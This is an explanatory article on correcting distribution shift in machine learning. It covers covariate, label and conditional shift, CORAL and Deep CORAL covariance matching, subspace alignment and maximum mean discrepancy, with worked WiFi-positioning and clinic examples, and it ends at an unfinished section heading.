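# Is matching covariances or learning a shared subspace enough to correct distribution shift?

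## What changes between training and deployment data?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a statistical model is trained on and the data it is used on. It is a common reason for a model to do well in testing and worse afterwards. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, give the example of a hospital that installs a new MRI scanner, whose images differ so much from those of other scanners that a system trained on the older images fails. Domain adaptation is the part of machine learning that tries to recover the lost performance, preferably without labelling new data. Some of its best-known methods need little computation. They adjust only averages and covariances, or they project both datasets into a lower-dimensional space. Whether these methods are enough depends on what changed between the two datasets.

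Indoor positioning by WiFi is a convenient example because the physics is simple. A phone can measure the signal strength of each nearby access point (the box that broadcasts the network), and signals weaken with distance. *Efficient Deep Learning Adaptation for Cross-Environment RSS-Based Indoor Localization* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) sets out the usual model, in which received power is proportional to the transmitter's power and to d^−α, where d is the distance and α a constant. On a logarithmic scale, the reading is r = c − α ln d + noise, where c includes the logarithm of the transmitter's power. If α = 3 and someone turns the access point down to half power, c drops by ln 2, about 0.69, and a phone 5 metres away gives the reading that a phone 6.3 metres away gave before. A positioning model that learned the old relation between reading and distance puts the phone in the wrong place, and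 more training on old readings would not help.

Walls and reflections make the formula unreliable indoors, so engineers usually rely on "fingerprints" instead. Surveyors record readings at known points on a grid, and a model learns to turn readings into positions. The survey is laborious and goes out of date. In *Graph-based Fingerprint Update Using Unlabelled WiFi Signals*, Chiu, Yin and colleagues (2025) counted 494 access points on a campus under renovation and 517 two months later, but only 193 were in both counts. A method that needs the same features in both datasets must use only those 193 or fill the gaps with a placeholder value.

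Where the equipment is more stable, the decay can be slow. In *Static vs. Dynamic Databases for Indoor Localization based on Wi-Fi Fingerprinting*, Tang, Gu and colleagues (2024) fitted a standard regression model to 24 days of readings from one floor of a university building and did not update it during the 20 test days. Its average error rose by about 12%, from 5.37 metres over the first five test days to 5.99 metres over the last five. The rise was uneven, with error as low on days 6 to 10 as on days 1 to 5. The causes they list include phone hotspots that move with their owners, replaced access points, microwave ovens, humidity and how the surveyor stands.

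New readings without positions take almost no effort to collect, because phones record them as people walk about. *Domain Adaptation via Transfer Component Analysis* (Pan, Tsang and colleagues, 2011) used a contest dataset of this sort. It had 621 readings with known positions from one period, and 3,128 from another period whose positions the model had to predict.

The labelled readings, and the distribution behind them, are the *source domain*. The readings that the model receives in use, and the distribution behind those, are the *target domain*. *Unsupervised domain adaptation* means adjusting a model to the target domain with labelled source data and unlabelled target data, as Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) define it in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*. "Unsupervised" refers only to the target, since the source data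 is labelled. Any such adjustment is judged against the *source-only baseline*, the model trained on source data and applied to the target unchanged. Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) list it as "Train Src" in *SKADA-Bench*, a benchmark of adaptation methods. When a correction does worse than this baseline, the result is called *negative transfer*. Zhuang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning*, trace the term to psychology, where it describes old habits that interfere with learning something new.

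### Three kinds of shift

Write x for the input (the readings, or a patient's symptoms) and y for the label (the position, or the diagnosis). The joint distribution P(x, y) is the probability of meeting a given input together with a given label, and it factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

The joint probability of an input and a label can be calculated starting from either one. In an invented example, a clinic sees 1,000 patients in August. Ten have pneumonia, and 9 of those cough; of the 990 without pneumonia, 99 cough. Starting from the label, the probability that a patient has pneumonia and coughs is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. Starting from the input, 108 of the 1,000 patients cough and 9 of those 108 have pneumonia, so the probability is 0.108 × 0.083 ≈ 0.009. The two factorisations matter because each splits the joint probability into different parts that might stay fixed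 when the data change.

Under *covariate shift*, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. Kouw and Loog's example is a survey on whether a city is overpopulated. Suppose half the population lives in the centre, where 80% think so, and half lives further out, where 20% do. A surveyor on the main square who meets three central residents for every outer one will hear "yes" 65% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. Where people live predicts their opinion equally well in the sample and in the city, but the sample has too many central residents. A model that had learned both rates would need no correction. Correction matters for simpler models, which fit best where source data are plentiful.

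Under *label shift*, P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia predictor trained in August and used during an outbreak. Pneumonia causes coughing as often as before, but more patients have it. If 90% of patients with pneumonia cough and 10% of other patients do, then a rise in the clinic's pneumonia rate from 1% to 20% raises the chance that a coughing patient has pneumonia from 8% to 69%. The P(y|x) that the predictor learned in August is then badly wrong.

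Under *conditional shift*, P(x|y) changes, so inputs within a class look different. For example, with the access point at half power, the same spot in the building produces different readings. *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on models for tabular data, uses a strict definition in which class proportions stay fixed. Lalou and colleagues use the term more loosely, for a change in either P(x|y) or P(y|x). This is understandable because a change in P(x|y) generally also changes P(x) and P(y|x), as *Causal Generative Domain Adaptation Networks* (2018) points out.

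Real data can combine different types of shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies the case where the ratio of target to source probability is a function of x times a function of y. If the function of y is constant, this is covariate shift, and if the function of x is constant, it is label shift. Any sequence of covariate and label shifts has this form.

### Means, covariances and a linear classifier

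The simple corrections use a few summary statistics rather than whole distributions. Two access points, A and B, are enough to illustrate these statistics. The table has four invented signal-strength readings in decibel-milliwatts (dBm), two from an office and two from a kitchen.

| Room | A | B | Distance from the mean (a, b) | After whitening | Score 2a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | −57 | −47 | (3, 3) | (1, 1) | 3 |
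| Office | −59 | −51 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 3 |
| Kitchen | −61 | −49 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | −3 |
| Kitchen | −63 | −53 | (−3, −3) | (−1, −1) | −3 |

The *mean* is the average of each column, −60 for A and −50 for B. The *variance* of A is the average squared distance from its mean, (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5, and B's is also 5. The *covariance* of A and B is the average of the products a × b, which is (9 − 1 − 1 + 9)/4 = 4. It is positive because the two signals tend to be strong together and weak together. The *covariance matrix* collects these numbers, with the variances on the diagonal and the covariance in the other places:

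[5 4]
[4 5]

With the mean, it makes up the first- and second-order statistics of the data.

On a chart, the four readings form a long, thin cloud. Its *principal components* are the directions of the cloud, in order of spread. The first runs along the line where A and B rise together and has a variance of 9. The second is at right angles to it and has a variance of 1. Keeping only the first component would describe each reading with one number instead of two and retain 90% of the total variance. That would be a mistake in this example, because the direction with the most variance doesn't hold all the information useful for the label. The second office reading and the first kitchen reading both fall at exactly zero on the first component, so they would become indistinguishable.

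*Whitening* rescales the data so that its spread (the square root of the variance) is 1 in every direction. Here the spread is 3 along the first component and 1 along the second, so whitening divides distances along the first by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. In terms of the original features, the new values are (2a − b)/3 and (2b − a)/3. The four readings become the corners of a square, each feature has variance 1, and the covariance between them is 0, so the covariance matrix is the identity. *Recolouring* is the opposite step, which stretches whitened data to give it a chosen covariance.

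A *linear classifier* multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and chooses a class by the sign of the total. Here the score 2a − b, or 2A − B + 70 in the raw readings, is 3 for both office readings and −3 for both kitchen readings. With two features, the boundary between the classes is a straight line. In *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, Kouw and Loog (2019) fit such a line to the ages and cholesterol levels of heart patients at a hospital in Budapest. The line works much less well for patients at a hospital in Long Beach, California, because the two groups differ in age.

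Suppose that access point A drops to half power, which lowers its readings by 3 dB. Every score falls by 6. The office readings go from 3 to −3, so the classifier labels every reading as kitchen and accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. The covariance matrix does not change. Only the mean of A moves, from −60 to −63, and this shift can be detected without labels. Subtracting each domain's own mean makes all four predictions correct again.

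The same subtraction can also do damage. Suppose the access point is untouched and everyone has gone to the kitchen. The mean of A also falls, to −62. The original classifier would be right about every phone, but subtracting the new mean would move both kitchen readings from −3 to 0, on the boundary.

### Why every method adds an assumption

With enough unlabelled target data, we can estimate P(x) in the target as precisely as we like, but these data contain no direct information about the labels. In the clinic example, if 260 patients in 1,000 now cough, compared with 108 in August, there are at least three possible explanations.

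| Story | What stays as in August | Pneumonia per 1,000 patients | Pneumonia among those who cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outbreak (label shift) | How often each group coughs | 200 | 69% |
| The clinic now attracts people because they cough (covariate shift) | What a cough implies | about 22 | 8% |
| A cold is going round (conditional shift) | The pneumonia rate | 10 | 3.5% |

The best rule for diagnosis depends on which story is true. In August, diagnosing nobody made the fewest errors and was right for 99% of patients. In an outbreak, that rule is right for 80%, and diagnosing everyone who coughs is right for 90%. If a cold is the cause, diagnosing nobody is still right for 99%, while diagnosing everyone who coughs is right for only 75%. So a correction that assumes label shift raises accuracy by 10 points in an outbreak and lowers it by 24 points if the cause is a cold, although the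 observed coughs are the same in both cases.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that knowing the source distribution and the target P(x) exactly is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy, unless the assumptions about the shift leave only one possible target P(y|x). In their example, the source is a mixture of two bell curves, one per class, and the target mixes the same curves in different proportions. Either covariate shift or label shift could explain that target, and every classifier's error differs between the two explanations.

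Some assumptions are strong enough to determine P(y|x) in the target data. Under covariate shift, P(y|x) carries over from the source if the target inputs lie within the range of the source inputs. Under label shift, P(x|y) is fixed, so P(x) determines the new class proportions. Conditional shift alone is too weak an assumption, according to *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020), but the problem becomes solvable if P(x|y) can change only in restricted ways, such as by moving and rescaling the features. Kouw and Loog also describe *concept shift*, where P(x) stays the same and P(y|x) changes, for instance because doctors widen the definition of a complication. Unlabelled data don't help with concept shift because their distribution is the same before and after.

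Pan and colleagues explicitly assume that some transformation of the inputs makes both P(x) and P(y|x) nearly the same across domains. They can check this for P(x), but not for P(y|x).

The source-only baseline also relies on an assumption, that what the model learned in the source still holds in the target. At half power that assumption failed, and the WiFi classifier got half its answers wrong. Whether to adapt the model depends on which assumption is closer to the truth in a given application. Knowing that somebody turned down an access point, or that there is an outbreak, can be better evidence of that than the unlabelled data.

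The corrections that need little compute fall into two families. CORAL (correlation alignment) and subspace alignment match second-order statistics. Transfer component analysis (Pan and colleagues' method) and transfer subspace learning find a shared subspace.

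## How does matching covariances work?

CORAL (correlation alignment) transforms the source data so that its covariance matrix is close to the target's, then trains an ordinary classifier on the transformed data. *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (Sun, Feng and Saenko, 2015) presented it as a method that takes four lines of code and needs no target labels. The premise is that domains differ in which features occur together. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Sun, Feng and Saenko, 2016) gives the example of Western films, where most people wear hats, so a "head" feature and a "hat" feature often occur together. Training images from elsewhere may lack that correlation, and CORAL adds it to them.

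### The objective and its solution

The first step is to standardise each domain separately, by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Every feature then has mean 0 and variance 1 in both domains. This corrects the predictions when an access point drops to half power, but makes them worse when everyone has gone to the kitchen. Standardising doesn't change the correlations between features, so the rest of the method corrects those.

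Let D_S be the source data, with one row per example and one column per feature, and let C_S and C_T be the covariance matrices of the two domains. Multiplying D_S by a matrix A replaces each feature with a weighted sum of the old ones. The covariance matrix then becomes AᵀC_S A, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. Sun and colleagues look for the A that brings this matrix closest to the target's:

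min over A of ‖AᵀC_S A − C_T‖²

The expression ‖…‖² is the squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of the squares of all the entries. If the source has some variance in every direction, there is an exact solution:

A = C_S^(−1/2) C_T^(1/2)

Here C^(1/2) is the matrix that gives C when multiplied by itself, and C^(−1/2) is its inverse. Substituting A into the objective shows why it works:

AᵀC_S A = C_T^(1/2) [C_S^(−1/2) C_S C_S^(−1/2)] C_T^(1/2) = C_T^(1/2) C_T^(1/2) = C_T

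The part in square brackets is the identity matrix, so the first factor of A whitens the source and the second recolours it with the target's covariance. Other matrices also transform the source covariance into exactly C_T. Song and Hong (2026) note this for the same problem in psychological statistics in *Reference-State Bootstrap Correction and Kernel Characterization of Residual-Based Fit Indices*.

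The four office and kitchen readings, with variances of 5 and a covariance of 4, can serve as the source. Suppose that in the target, a second building, the signals of A and B still rise together but less closely, with covariance matrix

[5 1.76]
[1.76 5]

The variances are 5 in both buildings, so standardising would divide everything by √5 and leave A unchanged. The example therefore keeps the original units and only subtracts each building's mean. The two matrices to calculate are

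C_S^(−1/2) = ⅓ × [2 −1; −1 2]  and  C_T^(1/2) = [2.2 0.4; 0.4 2.2]

where a semicolon separates the rows. Their product is A = [1.33 −0.47; −0.47 1.33]. Applied one after the other, they change the readings as follows.

| Room | Source (a, b) | Whitened | Recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | (3, 3) | (1, 1) | (2.6, 2.6) |
| Office | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1.8, −1.8) |
| Kitchen | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−1.8, 1.8) |
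| Kitchen | (−3, −3) | (−1, −1) | (−2.6, −2.6) |

In the last column, the variance of each feature is (6.76 + 3.24 + 3.24 + 6.76)/4 = 5, and the covariance is (6.76 − 3.24 − 3.24 + 6.76)/4 = 1.76, as intended. The labels stay with their rows throughout.

Sun and colleagues then train a linear support vector machine, which separates the classes with the widest possible gap. Training on the original source readings gives the score 2a − b, while training on the recoloured readings gives 5.5a − b, which relies more on access point A. The two scores classify some phones in the second building differently. If a phone's readings are 1 above the building's mean for A and 3 above it for B, the old score is −1 (kitchen) and the new one is 2.5 (office). The new answer is better if each room's readings look the same in both buildings once each building's readings have been whitened, but the unlabelled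 readings cannot confirm that they do.

### More features than examples

Images usually have too many features for the exact solution. Sun and colleagues mention a case with 795 source images and 4,096 features per image. After subtracting the mean, 795 points can vary along at most 794 directions. The variance is therefore zero in at least 3,302 directions, where whitening would divide by zero. The number of directions with non-zero variance is the *rank* of the covariance matrix.

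Multiplying by A cannot raise the rank, so the source can't imitate more of the target's principal components than it has directions of its own. Sun and colleagues therefore whiten only the directions in which the source varies, and recolour with only the r strongest components of the target, where r is the smaller of the two ranks:

A = U_S Σ_S^(+1/2) U_Sᵀ · U_T[1:r] Σ_T[1:r]^(1/2) U_T[1:r]ᵀ

The columns of U are the principal components and Σ holds their variances. The plus sign marks an inverse that skips the zeros.

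They state that this A is always optimal, but that is true only if the source varies along all r of those target components. Suppose that only access point A varies in the source and only B varies in the target, each with variance 1. Whitening keeps the A column and recolouring keeps the B column, so the formula gives a matrix of zeros, which turns all the source data into zeros. Moving A's readings into B's column would match the covariances exactly, but it would be a strange correction, since nothing suggests that a strong signal from A means the same as a strong signal from B.

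### The four-line algorithm and the added identity matrix

For speed and numerical stability, Sun and colleagues use a simpler version in practice:

```
C_S = cov(D_S) + I
C_T = cov(D_T) + I
D_S = D_S * C_S^(-1/2)    % whiten the source
D_S = D_S * C_T^(1/2)     % recolour with the target covariance
```

I is the identity matrix, so the first two lines add 1 to every variance. In general the added amount is λ, and the paper sets λ = 1. Both matrices then have positive variance in every direction, so the inverse always exists. With 795 source images, 2,817 target images and 4,096 features, the whole transformation takes under a minute on a laptop.

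The price is that the match is only partial. Along a direction that is a principal component of both domains, with variance s in the source and t in the target, the new source variance is

s × (t + λ) / (s + λ)

If s = 4 and t = 1, an exact match would give 1, but with λ = 1 the algorithm gives 4 × 2/5 = 1.6. The accuracy of the match depends on the size of the variances. If s is 354 and t is 177, the result is 177.5, which is almost exact. If s is 0.1 and t is 0.4, the result is 0.13, so the variance hardly changes. Standardising sets the variance of each feature to 1, but combinations of correlated features can have much larger or smaller variances. The largest value that Sun and colleagues report for the covariance matrix of one set of neural-network features is 354, compared with 27 for an older kind of image feature.

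In the two-building example, standardising turns the covariances into correlations of 0.8 in the source and 0.352 in the target. The four-line algorithm lowers the source's covariance from 0.8 to 0.62, which is 40% of the way to the target's 0.352, and lowers both variances from 1 to 0.89. The squared distance between the two matrices falls from 0.40 to 0.16.

Sun and colleagues varied λ from 0, where they used the low-rank formula, to 1, and found that target accuracy barely changed on the two shifts they plot. This suggests that an exact match in the low-variance directions adds little. An exact match is also worth avoiding because a covariance matrix for 4,096 features has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and 795 images cannot determine them all. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) explain that when a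 covariance matrix is nearly singular (its variance in some direction is close to zero), whitening greatly inflates directions that carry little information. They adjust each estimated variance separately instead of adding the same amount to all of them.

### Whitening both domains

A simpler idea is to whiten the source and the target, each with its own covariance matrix, and skip the recolouring, so that both have the identity as their covariance. Sun and colleagues write that this "will fail" because the two domains probably lie on different subspaces. Some algebra shows that their explanation is only partly right.

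Let x be a source example and u a target example, both as rows, and suppose that both covariance matrices have full rank. If we whiten both domains and train a linear classifier with weights v, the scores are

source: x C_S^(−1/2) v  target: u C_T^(−1/2) v

If we use CORAL and train a linear classifier with weights w, the scores are

source: x C_S^(−1/2) C_T^(1/2) w  target: u w

Setting w = C_T^(−1/2) v makes the second pair of scores identical to the first. So any classifier that one procedure can produce has a counterpart in the other that makes the same predictions in both domains. If training chooses between classifiers only by their scores on the labelled source data, and one of them is best, both procedures make the same predictions. In the example, whitening both buildings leads to a classifier that uses only the first whitened feature. In the second building's units, that feature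 is proportional to 5.5a − b, which is CORAL's rule.

The same argument covers the reverse correction, which whitens the target and recolours it with the source's covariance, though Sun and colleagues report that this correction does worse than CORAL in their experiments. The argument also covers the four-line algorithm at any rank, provided whitening both domains uses the same added identity. The procedures can still differ for two reasons.

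Most linear classifiers penalize large weights, including the support vector machine in Sun and colleagues' experiments. Holstege and colleagues show that whitening does not change which predictions a linear model can make, but does change the size of the penalty on each one. Applying their calculation to CORAL gives a penalty on each whitened weight equal to its square divided by the target's variance in that direction. In the second building the variances along the two principal components are 6.76 and 3.24, so the penalty on the same weight is about twice as large for the second component as for the first. CORAL's classifier therefore favours directions in which the target varies a lot, unlike a classifier trained after whitening both domains. With 4,096 features and 795 examples, many classifiers fit the source labels perfectly, so the penalty determines which one training selects.

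That preference helps when the strongest directions separate the classes, but they may not. Holstege and colleagues simulated 1,000 training examples with one reliable feature, many noise features, and one misleading feature on a scale five times larger. The misleading feature agreed with the label for 90% of training examples but only half of test examples. A classifier trained on the raw data relied heavily on it. After whitening, test accuracy was nearly perfect as long as there were fewer noise features than examples.

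Sun and colleagues' other reason, low rank, has some merit. If we skip the missing directions, CORAL is the same as whitening both domains and allowing weight only on directions in which the target varies. Without that restriction, a classifier can fit the source labels using directions in which the target doesn't vary, and those weights do nothing to separate target examples. But CORAL can't help if the domains vary in no common direction. For example, when only access point A varies in the source and only B varies in the target, both procedures give every target phone the same score.

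Sun and colleagues themselves whiten both domains in their 2016 chapter. Their method for detecting objects in images, CORAL-LDA, uses linear discriminant analysis, which calculates a classifier's weights directly from the class means and the covariance matrix. They take the difference between the class means in the whitened source data and use it as the weights for the whitened target data. For the original target features, the weights are C_T^(−1/2) C_S^(−1/2) (μ₁ − μ₀), the same as linear discriminant analysis would give on recoloured source data.

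Others have built on whitening each domain separately. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation using Feature-Whitening and Consensus Loss*, Roy, Siarohin and colleagues (2019) put whitening layers inside a neural network, with separate statistics for source and target. They trained it on photographs of house numbers and tested it on handwritten digits. Accuracy stayed below 90% when the layers only standardised each feature. It rose as the layers whitened features together in larger groups, up to four, and dropped with groups of eight, probably because small batches give poor estimates of larger covariance matrices. *WhiteCon* (2026) applies the idea to regression, where the label is a number.

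Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, give a condition under which whitening each domain makes sense. Suppose the same underlying features relate to the labels in the same way in every domain, but each domain shows a different linear transformation of those features. Whitening then undoes each transformation, apart from a possible rotation. They whiten several training domains separately and fit one classifier to all of them. Its accuracy on unseen domains matched or beat that of earlier methods, and fell when they removed the whitening. For a new domain with unlabelled data, they propose whitening with that domain's covariance, which requires no retraining.

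### Eigenvectors alone, and kernels

Earlier methods found the top k principal components (eigenvectors of the covariance matrix) in each domain and rotated one set towards the other. Sun and colleagues object that this ignores the variances along those components (the eigenvalues) and requires someone to choose k. The two buildings have the same principal components, so there is nothing to rotate, but the variances along them are 9 and 1 in the source and 6.76 and 3.24 in the target. CORAL corrects this difference. An advantage of keeping only the top components is that it discards the directions that small samples estimate worst, whereas CORAL relies on λ to limit their influence.

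CORAL's objective is also a special case of *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a way of measuring how far apart two distributions are. MMD uses a *kernel*, a function that scores the similarity of two examples and corresponds to a list of features calculated from each one. The distance is the gap between the two domains' averages of those features. For two signals a and b, the degree-2 polynomial kernel (1 + xᵀy)² corresponds to the list

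1, √2 a, √2 b, a², b², √2 ab

The averages of these are the means, the mean squares and the mean product, so the distance depends only on first- and second-order statistics. *Hilbert space embeddings and metrics on probability measures* (2009) gives the squared distance as

2‖μ_S − μ_T‖² + ‖C_S − C_T + μ_Sμ_Sᵀ − μ_Tμ_Tᵀ‖²

where μ_S and μ_T are the two means. Standardising makes both means zero and leaves ‖C_S − C_T‖², which is the quantity that CORAL minimises. Sun and colleagues call the two objectives similar, but for standardised data they are identical. *CPDA* (2026), a paper on adapting models for time series, makes the same identification. It follows that this distance is zero whenever the means and covariances agree, even if the distributions differ in other ways.

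A Gaussian kernel, whose similarity score decays with the distance between two examples, can in principle detect any difference between distributions. In practice, what it detects depends on its *bandwidth* σ, the distance over which the score decays. Song and Hong prove that for standardised data, the squared MMD approaches ‖C_S − C_T‖²/(2σ⁴) as σ grows. So with a wide enough kernel, MMD also mostly compares covariances.

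Sun and colleagues point out two differences between CORAL and MMD methods. CORAL has a closed-form solution, and it transforms only the source, whereas MMD methods usually apply the same transformation to both domains. They argue that a shared transformation can only look for a space that ignores the differences between domains, while a one-sided transformation can bridge them.

### Deep CORAL

The linear version of CORAL takes features as given. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, instead train a neural network to produce features whose covariances already agree. During training, batches of labelled source images and unlabelled target images pass through the same network. At a chosen layer with d outputs, the network's training objective includes the CORAL loss:

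CORAL loss = ‖C_S − C_T‖² / (4d²)

C_S and C_T are now the covariance matrices of that layer's outputs for the two batches. Dividing by d² averages over the entries of the matrix, and the 4 cancels when one differentiates the loss. Training then minimises

classification loss on the source + λ × CORAL loss

where λ is a weight, unrelated to the λ in the four-line algorithm. The total can include CORAL losses for several layers, each with its own weight. Sun and Saenko applied it to the final layer, which had 31 outputs for 31 kinds of office object, and chose λ so that the two terms were about equal at the end of training.

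The classification term is essential because the CORAL loss has useless solutions. If the network sends every image to the same point, both covariance matrices are zero and so is the loss, but no classifier could tell the images apart. Shrinking all the outputs to a tenth of their size also divides every covariance by 100 and the CORAL loss by 10,000, without making the domains any more alike. The classification loss prevents a full collapse by forcing the network to keep the source classes apart, but it does not directly separate the target classes, because the target images have no labels.

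Sun and Saenko trained on product photos from Amazon and tested on webcam images. With the CORAL loss, target accuracy was much better and source accuracy stayed high. Without the loss, the covariance distance between the domains grew to at least 100 times its value with the loss. This distance grows with the fourth power of the size of the outputs, so outputs only 3.2 times larger would be enough to explain a 100-fold difference.

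Deep CORAL also gives up two features of the linear method. Both domains share the network's weights, so the transformation is no longer one-sided, although Sun and colleagues mention in their chapter that other arrangements are possible. The loss also ignores the means, because each covariance matrix is calculated after subtracting that batch's own mean. In the half-power example, a CORAL loss on the readings would be zero, even though the classifier gets half of its answers wrong. *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026) still uses Deep CORAL's loss, including its 1/(4d²) factor, in models that identify radioactive materials from their gamma rays.

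## How does learning a shared subspace work?

Subspace methods project the source and target data into a space with fewer dimensions, where the two domains look more alike, and train the classifier there. Unlike CORAL, which reshapes the source data but keeps every feature, they discard some of the information in the data. Each method has its own rule for choosing which directions to keep, and the remaining errors depend largely on that choice.

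### Subspace alignment

Fernando, Habrard and colleagues (2014), in *Subspace Alignment For Domain Adaptation*, give each domain its own subspace and then line the two up. After standardising the features, they find the principal components of the source and the target separately and keep the d strongest of each. These become the columns of two matrices, X_S and X_T, with one row per original feature. The next step is to find the d × d matrix M that brings the source's axes as close as possible to the target's:

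min over M of ‖X_S M − X_T‖²

The columns of X_S have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so X_SᵀX_S is the identity matrix and the expression splits into two parts:

‖X_S M − X_T‖² = ‖M − X_SᵀX_T‖² + (a term without M)

The best choice is therefore M = X_SᵀX_T. Each entry of M is the cosine of the angle between one source component and one target component. The leftover term measures how far the target's axes lie outside the source subspace, and no choice of M can reduce it.

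The source examples then have the coordinates D_S X_S M and the target examples D_T X_T, where D_S and D_T are the source and target datasets. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each target example the label of the closest source example, though a support vector machine also works. The correction needs two principal component analyses and a few matrix multiplications.

Two separate subspaces can be better than one. For example, suppose access point C in a building was off during the survey, and access point A is off when people use the system. Readings from A and B rise and fall together in the source, and readings from B and C do so in the target. If we subtract each domain's mean from its readings and write 0 for an access point that is off, the strongest component is (1, 1, 0)/√2 in the source and (0, 1, 1)/√2 in the target. With d = 1, M is a single number, ½.

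Similarity for a linear model is usually measured by the dot product, which is 0 for a survey reading of (4, 0, 0), from a spot where only A is stronger than average, and a later reading of (0, 2, 2). After alignment the survey reading has the coordinate 4/√2 × ½ = 1.41 and the later reading has 4/√2 = 2.83, so the product is 4. The two readings are now similar because a strong A usually came with a strong B in the survey, and a strong B now usually comes with a strong C. Fernando and colleagues argue that a single common subspace can use only the features that both domains share. Connections like the one through B could be useful on the campus that Chiu and colleagues surveyed, where most access points appeared in only one of the two counts. They are reliable only if B's relation to position has not changed.

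M also shrinks the source data, most strongly along directions that make a large angle with the target subspace. In this example it halves every source coordinate. If the two subspaces are at right angles, M is zero and maps every source example to the same point. CORAL fails in the same way when only A varies in the source and only B varies in the target.

The number of components, d, matters more than the alignment. If d equals the number of features, X_S M equals X_T, so both domains go through the same rotation. Rotation preserves distances, so a nearest-neighbour classifier gives the same answers as it would on the standardised data. Any benefit comes from discarding the part of each source example outside the source's strongest components, and then the part outside the target's. *Source code for skada._subspace* (Gnassounou, Flamary and colleagues), part of a Python library of adaptation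 methods, keeps all the components unless the user sets a number. When there are more examples than features, this default has no effect on distances beyond subtracting each domain's own mean.

To check whether alignment brings domains together, Fernando and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell source images from target images, averaging its accuracy over 12 shifts between four collections of object photographs. The classifier was right for 98.1% of the original images. Projecting both domains onto the source's components didn't help (99.0%), and neither did projecting both onto the target's. The geodesic flow kernel, an earlier method that averages over a continuous path of subspaces between the source's and the target's, reduced accuracy to 74.3%. Subspace alignment reduced it to 53.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that the domains overlap after alignment,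 but not that each target class overlaps with the right source class.

### How many components to keep

Principal components from a small sample are unreliable when neighbouring variances are close. If the 20th component has a variance of 4.0 and the 21st has 3.9, another sample could easily reverse their order, and a subspace that stops at 20 would then contain a different direction. Fernando and colleagues turn this into a limit on d. They compare the matrix X_S M X_Tᵀ calculated from a sample with the one that unlimited data would give, and prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the two differ by at most

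8 d^(3/2) B (1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2)) × [ 1/(√n_S · g_S) + 1/(√n_T · g_T) ]

Here n_S and n_T are the numbers of examples, B is the greatest length of any example, and g_S and g_T are the gaps between the d-th and the next variance in each domain. Someone who can tolerate a difference of γ should therefore accept only values of d for which the smaller gap g satisfies

g ≥ (1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2)) × 16 d^(3/2) B / (γ √n)

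where n is the smaller of the two sample sizes. Doubling d makes the required gap 2.8 times larger, and four times as much data halves it. Actual gaps tend to shrink as d grows, so beyond some value, d_max, the condition fails. Fernando and colleagues then try every d up to d_max and choose the one with the lowest error in two-fold cross-validation on the source, training on half of the labelled examples and testing on the other half. For a shift from webcam images to the Caltech collection, with γ = 10⁵ and δ = 0.1, they found d_max = 22 and chose d = 20.

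In this example, however, the guarantee that the matrices differ by less than 100,000 would hold for any data. X_S M X_Tᵀ is a product of two projections onto 22 dimensions, so its norm is at most √22, about 4.7, and two such matrices differ by at most 9.4. The formula is still a sensible rule of thumb, since it allows fewer components when samples are small or gaps are narrow, but γ is in effect a tuning parameter for d_max.

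A stable M can also be wrong for the target. Cross-validation uses source labels, so it chooses the number of components, d, that works best in the source. The choice of d therefore also depends on Fernando and colleagues' assumption that the rule linking inputs to labels is roughly the same in both domains.

Cross-validation is slow when there are many features. An alternative is to estimate the number of dimensions of each domain separately, from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a typical example. This was almost 100 times faster on one kind of very long image descriptor.

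### Variances along the aligned axes

Subspace alignment matches the directions of the principal components but ignores how much the data vary along them. Standardising the features first does not solve this, because the variances along the components can still differ, as Sun and Saenko (2015) point out in *Subspace Distribution Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. In the CORAL example, the two buildings have the same principal components, so M is the identity and alignment changes nothing, even though the variances along them are 9 and 1 in one building and 6.76 and 3.24 in the other.

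Their correction multiplies each aligned coordinate by the ratio of the target's spread to the source's. Let E_S and E_T be diagonal matrices that hold the variances along the components. The source data become

D_S X_S (X_SᵀX_T) (E_S^(−1/2) E_T^(1/2)) X_Tᵀ

The final X_Tᵀ turns the coordinates back into the original features, so the classifier applies directly to target data. In the example, the two factors are √(6.76/9) = 0.87 and √(3.24/1) = 1.8, and the corrected source readings are the same as with CORAL.

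The order of the factors matters when the source and target components differ. E_S holds the variances along the source's axes, but the formula divides by them after M has already moved the data onto the target's axes. Suppose the source has variances of 9 and 1 along its two axes, and the target's axes are rotated 45 degrees from these. After the rotation, the source's variance is 5 along both target axes. Dividing by 9 and 1 then leaves the first variance at 0.56 times its intended value and the second at 5 times. Whitening before the rotation, as CORAL's low-rank formula does, avoids the error. Even so, Sun and Saenko report that their formula gives better average accuracy than subspace alignment for every d they tried between 10 and 100.

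Fernando and colleagues justify alignment by treating both domains as bell curves centred on zero and measuring their difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Aligning the strongest axes tends to reduce this divergence. The two buildings' axes already agree, but their divergence is still 0.26, and only changing the variances can bring it to zero.

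### Maximum mean discrepancy and the kernel matrix

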